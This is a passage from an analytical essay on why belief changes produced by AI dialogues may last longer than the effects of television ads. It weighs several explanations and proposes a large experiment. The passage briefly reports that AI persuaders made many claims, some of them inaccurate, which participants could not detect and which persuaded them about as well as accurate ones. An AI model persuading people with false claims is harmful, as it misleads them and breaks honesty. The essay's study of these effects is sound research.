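Even under these assumptions, the conspiracy dialogues would keep about half of their effect after two months, far more than the curves for presidential ads predict after six weeks. But this holds only if the published estimate compares the treated and control groups. The five-week results are less certain, because the estimates for ads are very uncertain and shares of 20% to 25% aren't clearly different from them.

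The tuition video's effect lasted about as well as the chatbot's, which suggests that much of the apparent gap between television and AI could come from how researchers ran the studies or from what people heard afterwards. But the video also differed from the presidential ads in length and subject, so study design may explain only part of the gap.

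## What else could explain the difference?

Study design may explain part of the difference in how long the effects of television ads and the conspiracy dialogues lasted. The rest could come from what kind of opinion changed, how carefully people thought, whether the message answered their own reasons, what they heard afterwards, or how they stored the change in memory. The existing follow-ups can test some of these explanations' predictions, but most experiments on how AI persuades measured only the immediate effect.

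### Beliefs about facts and evaluations of candidates

A belief that something happened may depend on a few pieces of evidence, and someone who learns that the evidence was wrong has little reason to return to the belief. An evaluation of a candidate combines many considerations, such as party, character and record. An ad usually changes only one of them, and the others remain after the ad is forgotten.

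If this explains the difference, the effects of messages about facts should outlast those of messages about policies or candidates, even in the same medium. A message that changes both a belief and an evaluation should change the belief for longer than the evaluation. The televised issue ads fit this prediction, since voters still remembered a fact from one of them after the persuasion had faded.

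Most of the other follow-ups don't fit this explanation. Fact-checks, which target factual beliefs, kept about 40% of their effect after two weeks, while op-eds about policy kept about half after thirty days. Deep canvassing changed policy views for more than four months. In the antisemitism experiment, about half of the change in belief remained after five weeks, as did about half of the improvement in feelings among people who started with unfavourable views of Jews. The estimate for feelings is rough, but there is no sign that the beliefs lasted longer.

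The category of factual beliefs may be too broad. Esther Boissin, a researcher at Cornell University, suggested to PsyPost that some beliefs rest on misunderstandings, while others are tied to identity or group loyalty (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*). The claim that fraud decided the 2020 election is about a matter of fact, yet AI dialogues changed belief in it by only about 3 points. Boissin and her colleagues plan to test political attitudes and beliefs that have no clear true or false answer. A follow-up some weeks later would also show whether changes in those beliefs fade faster.

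### Does careful thinking make a change last?

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking through a message's arguments and relating them to what you already know. The model describes two ways in which a message can persuade:

- People who care about the topic and have a chance to think examine the arguments. If the arguments seem good, they form a new attitude and store it in long-term memory. Psychologists call this the central route.
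- People with less motivation rely on simple cues, such as the number of arguments or the credibility of the source. This is the peripheral route, and the resulting attitude is weaker and less likely to last.

A viewer who half-watches an ad between programmes will probably take the peripheral route. Participants in the conspiracy experiment had to write down their theory and their reasons for believing it, then read a long reply to those reasons. If the model is right, the dialogue's effect should therefore last longer.

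The evidence that central-route attitudes last longer is limited, even though the model is well known. Hill and colleagues cite a review that supports the idea, but it covered few studies, and some of those had problems with validity. They also describe an internet experiment on urban growth by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman. Strong arguments changed people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared 21 days later. The change lasted among the few people who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think hard.

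*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a related pattern in data from the 2024 conspiracy experiment. About 12 days after the dialogue, participants answered questions about whether people should revise their beliefs in response to evidence. The dialogue's immediate effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in open-mindedness on this measure (95% interval 0.5 to 6.9). But people who had changed their minds might have described themselves as more open-minded afterwards. The analysis also doesn't show whether the effect lasted longer in more open-minded people.

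The election course is a problem for this explanation. Its lessons and quizzes must have taken more effort than an eight-minute conversation, yet about two-thirds of the effect was gone after two weeks. Perhaps people can study for a quiz without asking themselves whether the lessons are convincing, but then we can't test the explanation until we can measure that kind of thinking.

AI dialogues may also discourage careful thought. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI's long replies arrived in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write much shorter ones. Readers therefore had less time to think of objections to the AI's arguments.

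Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, as you would expect if people were responding to the number of claims, a peripheral cue. But a careful reader can also accept a false statistic, especially without a chance to look it up.

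If the AI persuaded mainly through the peripheral route, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. The follow-up showed no sign of faster fading, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. The elaboration likelihood model could therefore explain either lasting change or rapid fading after an AI dialogue, depending on how closely people read. Nobody has yet measured how closely people read and then followed the same people for months.

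### Evidence that answers a person's own reasons

An ad gives viewers one more reason to like a candidate without changing their other reasons. A tailored rebuttal addresses the reasons someone already has for a belief. If the person gives up those reasons, the belief may have little left to support it, even after they have forgotten the details of the conversation. If this explanation is right, the effect of tailored evidence should last longer than that of general evidence that changes beliefs by the same amount at first.

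Costello and colleagues tested which parts of the conspiracy dialogue matter by changing one feature at a time. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of it. The table shows how much belief fell in each.

| Version of the dialogue | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
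| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before the person gave detailed reasons | 10.3 |
| AI told to use no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the dialogue without facts or reasoning differed clearly from the standard one. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Just the facts*, gave the sample as 1,297 and reported no effect when the AI presented no counterevidence. The revised estimate, a 3.8-point drop in belief, is small but above zero (1.4 to 6.3). Some of that drop may not reflect persuasion, because this experiment had no control group and belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group.

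The similar results in the other rows are less conclusive than they look. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the standard effect, so a feature that contributed 2 or 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The second experiment, with 903 believers and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether the effect requires a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 11.8 points after a single AI message that answered the person's reasons. After adjustment for the control group and starting beliefs, the single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (58% to 101%). Most of the immediate effect therefore doesn't require a back-and-forth, although one may help.

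These results show that the evidence matters, but not whether tailoring does, because every version with evidence was tailored to the participant. Leaving a person's own evidence out of the rated statement didn't reduce the effect, so people were doing more than conceding a detail.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested tailoring more directly. Some models received information about the participant, sometimes including the person's initial attitude and written reasons for it. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64). But participants could raise their own reasons in any conversation, so models without this information could also tailor their replies to some extent. Tailoring might also matter more for conspiracy theories, where two believers may rely on completely different evidence.

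#### Does it matter that the persuader is an AI?

People might accept evidence from an AI because they think of it as neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025). About half discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Everyone talked with GPT-4o, but the researchers told some people that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

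Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other claims. Many people in the expert group seem to have accepted the label, since 45% later described their partner in words that implied a human and 21% suspected an AI. The experiment had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much belief would have fallen anyway. That doesn't affect the comparison between labels.

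The source can still matter in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people were less likely to find a model persuasive when researchers had led them to see it as politically biased. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots work despite people seeing them as AI. In three experiments pooled by Costello and colleagues, trust in AI also made some difference, but the dialogue still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust.

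In both *Just the Facts* and the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, participants rated their belief again right after the conversation. Neither study measured whether the change lasted, so the results help explain why belief fell but not why the drop might last.

The existing follow-ups offer little evidence that tailoring makes belief change last. The dialogues about antisemitic theories used the same tailored method as the 2024 experiment, and their effect roughly halved in five weeks. The tuition video was the same for everyone, yet it kept as large a share of its effect as the chatbot did.

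*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that dialogues produced no lasting improvement in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. If that is generally true, any lasting change in belief probably comes from what people learned about the particular claim rather than from learning to judge evidence better.

### Do more facts make the effect last?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage over human persuaders to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in one conversation. The AI normally made about 37. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points.

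Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjustment for claims, the difference between AI and humans was no longer statistically significant. The speed and length limits changed more than the number of claims, so comparing results with and without those limits can't by itself isolate the effect of claims. But in an analysis of claims and words together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

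If the number of claims explained the whole 4.2-point difference, each doubling of claims would add about 2.6 points. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (−0.5 to 2.5). At 2.6 points per doubling, the extra claims would have added about 1.6 points. That is within the interval, so the coaching result is consistent with this explanation.

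Claim density explains persuasion less well when the topic is a conspiracy theory. The short-reply version in *Just the Facts* contained about 18 claims instead of 26, which should have reduced its effect by about 1.5 points. But its effect was an estimated 2.7 points larger, though the interval (−1.5 to 6.9) just includes the predicted reduction. A few well-chosen facts may matter more when a belief rests on particular pieces of evidence.

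Even where claim density explains the size of an effect, it doesn't explain how long the effect lasts. Researchers have linked the number of claims only to the immediate effect. Suppose a conversation with many claims has an effect of 14 points, and one with fewer claims has an effect of 10. If 40% of each effect remains after a month, the first will still be larger, at 5.6 points compared with 4, but both will have faded at the same rate.

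A larger effect stays detectable for longer. If both effects had a half-life of 23 days, the 14-point effect would take about 11 days longer than the 10-point one to fall to the same level. That delay is far too short to explain a difference between days and months.

Extra claims would explain why belief change lasts only if they increased the share of the initial change that remains. They could reduce that share if people are impressed by the number of claims without examining them. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the number of claims and surveying people again a month later.

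### Rivals who answer back

During a campaign, a voter who moves towards one candidate soon hears reasons to move back. Few people hear new arguments for an old conspiracy theory, so someone who has started to doubt it may hear nothing that restores the belief. If this explains the difference, how long persuasion lasts depends largely on what people hear afterwards, and the same message should have a longer-lasting effect where nobody replies to it.

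Several earlier results fit the idea that persuasion fades faster when people hear competing messages afterward. COVID-19 fact-checks had no detectable effect after a month or more of heavy pandemic news, and Fox viewers returned to their old opinions when they resumed watching Fox. The op-eds and the tuition video kept about half of their effect for a month, and their participants probably heard less from the other side. However, these comparisons involve different topics and people, and none of the researchers randomized how much opposition participants encountered after the message.

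In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman ran an experiment on competing messages over time. A frame presents an issue in terms of one consideration. A campaign might present a building project as a source of homes, and its opponents might answer with a counter-frame about lost countryside. Chong and Druckman examined when counter-frames work and whether repeating them helps.

The best strategy depended on the audience. Under some conditions, people motivated to form strong opinions in response to the first frame tended to defend those opinions against later counter-frames. So hearing the other side doesn't always undo a change of mind. Competing messages may matter most for people who gave the first one little thought.

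Some effects have survived opposition, as those of deep canvassing did in Miami and in the immigration experiment.

This explanation makes it harder to account for how quickly the effects of television ads fade. The issue ad and the ads in the 2006 races lost at least half their effect within a day or two. To cause this, rivals would have to reach many of the same viewers almost immediately. That might happen in a race where both sides advertise every evening, but it is less likely for an interest group's ad about immigration or discrimination.

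Conspiracy believers may not be as isolated from supporting arguments as this explanation assumes. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants how many people close to them agreed with the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group. These participants were probably the most likely to hear the theory defended afterwards. A later survey could have shown whether their belief recovered faster than other people's.

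Conspiracy theories about events still in the news would be another test, because their supporters keep producing new arguments. But the follow-ups on these theories didn't measure the original belief.

### Running tallies and opinions built from memory

Two people can respond to the same ad in different ways. One updates an overall opinion of the candidate, often called a running tally, and remembers the new opinion. Psychologists call this online processing, a term unrelated to the internet. The other watches the ad without forming a judgement, then answers a survey question with whatever comes to mind, which produces a memory-based opinion.

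The two processes should produce different rates of decay. A memory-based opinion changes back once the message no longer comes to mind, while a running tally can stay changed after the person has forgotten the message, until new information moves it.

Hill and colleagues describe two experiments that support different conclusions. In one, Milton Lodge and his colleagues gave people a list of positions held by made-up candidates. Later, they evaluated the candidates and tried to recall the positions. The participants' evaluations reflected the whole list, including positions they had forgotten, which suggests that they had kept a running tally.

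A researcher named Mitchell repeated the basic procedure over several weeks, with one new position a week. This time, each evaluation depended mostly on the latest position. Participants kept a tally but didn't use it when they gave their weekly evaluations. Real campaigns also deliver information gradually, so Mitchell's experiment may be the better guide to how voters respond to ads.

Suppose that people with running tallies account for a share *s* of the immediate effect and keep all of it. The rest depends on memory, and *m* is the share of that part still remembered after a given time. Then

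share left = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

If *m* halves every two days, it is practically zero after six weeks, and only *s* remains. The fitted curves for presidential ads would then imply an *s* of about 5% to 10%. The 14% of the AI's effect on British policy attitudes that remained after months could also be a lasting part of this kind. If the published estimate for the 2024 conspiracy experiment holds up, and everything stored in memory had faded by two months, *s* would have to be at least 86% in that experiment.

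One reason so many more people would keep a tally of an AI's arguments could be that they expected to give an opinion. People tend to weigh each piece of information as it arrives when they know they will have to make a judgement. Participants had just rated their belief from 0 to 100, so they may have expected to rate it again, whereas television viewers have no such reason to keep a tally.

However, participants in the political AI experiments also gave ratings before and after their conversations, and most of the effect still faded. Expecting to be asked again therefore can't explain the difference on its own.

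The people who can be persuaded could also differ between campaigns and the conspiracy experiments. Hill and colleagues point out that voters who keep a tally have often chosen a candidate before the last weeks of a campaign. Those who can still be persuaded are more likely to rely on whatever they remember. The conspiracy experiments recruited believers whether they kept a tally or relied on memory, so a larger share of participants may have formed lasting opinions.

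The evidence on memory is mixed. People who forgot a correction were much more likely to return to the false belief, as we would expect if persuasion fades because people forget. But viewers remembered the issue ads that had stopped persuading them, and helping people remember a fact-check about the French election didn't strengthen its effect. A person may recall a message when asked about it and still not think of it when asked for an opinion.

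Running tallies can explain almost any rate of decay if we decide afterwards how many people kept one. To test this explanation, researchers would have to predict that number in advance or change it experimentally.

### How well does each explanation fit?

In the table, "fits" means that the explanation would lead you to expect the finding, and "unclear" means that it could go either way.

| Finding | Factual belief | Effortful thinking | Tailored evidence | Rival messages | Running tally |
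|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Televised issue ad: gone within a day | fits | fits | fits | doesn't fit | unclear |
| Election fact-checks: 49% after one week, 34% after two | doesn't fit | unclear | fits | fits | unclear |
| Op-eds: about half after 30 days | doesn't fit | unclear | doesn't fit | fits | unclear |
| Tuition chatbot and video: 57% and 56% after five weeks | doesn't fit | unclear | doesn't fit | fits | unclear |
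| Immigration canvassing: 73% after about 4.5 months | doesn't fit | fits | unclear | doesn't fit | unclear |
| Election course: about a third after two weeks | unclear | doesn't fit | fits | unclear | unclear |
| Antisemitic theories: about 49% after five weeks | doesn't fit | unclear | doesn't fit | unclear | unclear |
| AI on British policy: 14% after five to ten months | fits | unclear | unclear | fits | fits |
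| 2024 conspiracy dialogue: nearly all after two months (provisional) | fits | fits | fits | fits | fits |

All five explanations fit the 2024 result, so it can't help us choose between them. The difference between factual beliefs and evaluations explains the other studies' results least well. Competition from rival messages explains them best, but it doesn't account for the fastest fading, and most of the evidence for it comes from comparing unrelated experiments.

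The explanations can also work together. For example, tailored evidence may encourage careful thought, which may then help people resist opposing messages.

### An experiment that could separate them

Existing studies usually change the topic and the medium together, so a better experiment would test every topic in every medium.

A study could recruit people who believe a well-known conspiracy theory and haven't firmly chosen between two candidates. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of the two topics, then to an AI dialogue, a video or an unrelated conversation. Pilot tests would help them choose dialogues and videos with similar immediate effects. Everyone would answer the same kinds of questions right afterward and again one week, one month and three months later.

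Half of each group would then receive opposing messages every week, while the other half received messages about something else. The opposing messages would be the rival candidate's ads or arguments for the conspiracy theory. Promoting a conspiracy theory raises an ethical problem, so the researchers would need to choose a fairly harmless one and correct the arguments at the end.

This design combines two topics, three kinds of message and two levels of opposition, making 12 groups. It would directly test whether topic, medium or later opposition matters most. The table shows the extra steps needed to test the other explanations.

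| Explanation | What the researchers would add | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | ask about a fact and an evaluation within each topic | the change in the factual belief lasts longer in both media |
| Effortful thinking | give a random half time to write down objections and replies | the extra thought increases the share that remains |
| Tailored evidence | give some people general evidence with the same number of claims | the tailored version keeps a larger share of its effect |
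| Rival messages | nothing further | opposition makes the conspiracy effect fade as quickly as the campaign effect |
| Running tally | tell a random half before the message that they will have to judge it | the warning makes the change last, even among people who forget the message |

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose a dialogue and a video about the same topic both start with a 10-point effect, and after a month one effect has shrunk to 8 points and the other to 5. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for people's starting views, about 700 people per group would have to return for an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference. Detecting a 3-point change in that difference from one topic to another would take about 1,400 per group, because the researchers would have to compare four averages instead of two.

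For all 12 groups, that means about 16,800 people at the one-month survey, which requires 24,000 at the start if 70% return. The extra steps would require more people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had more than three times as many participants across its three experiments, so a study of this size is feasible.
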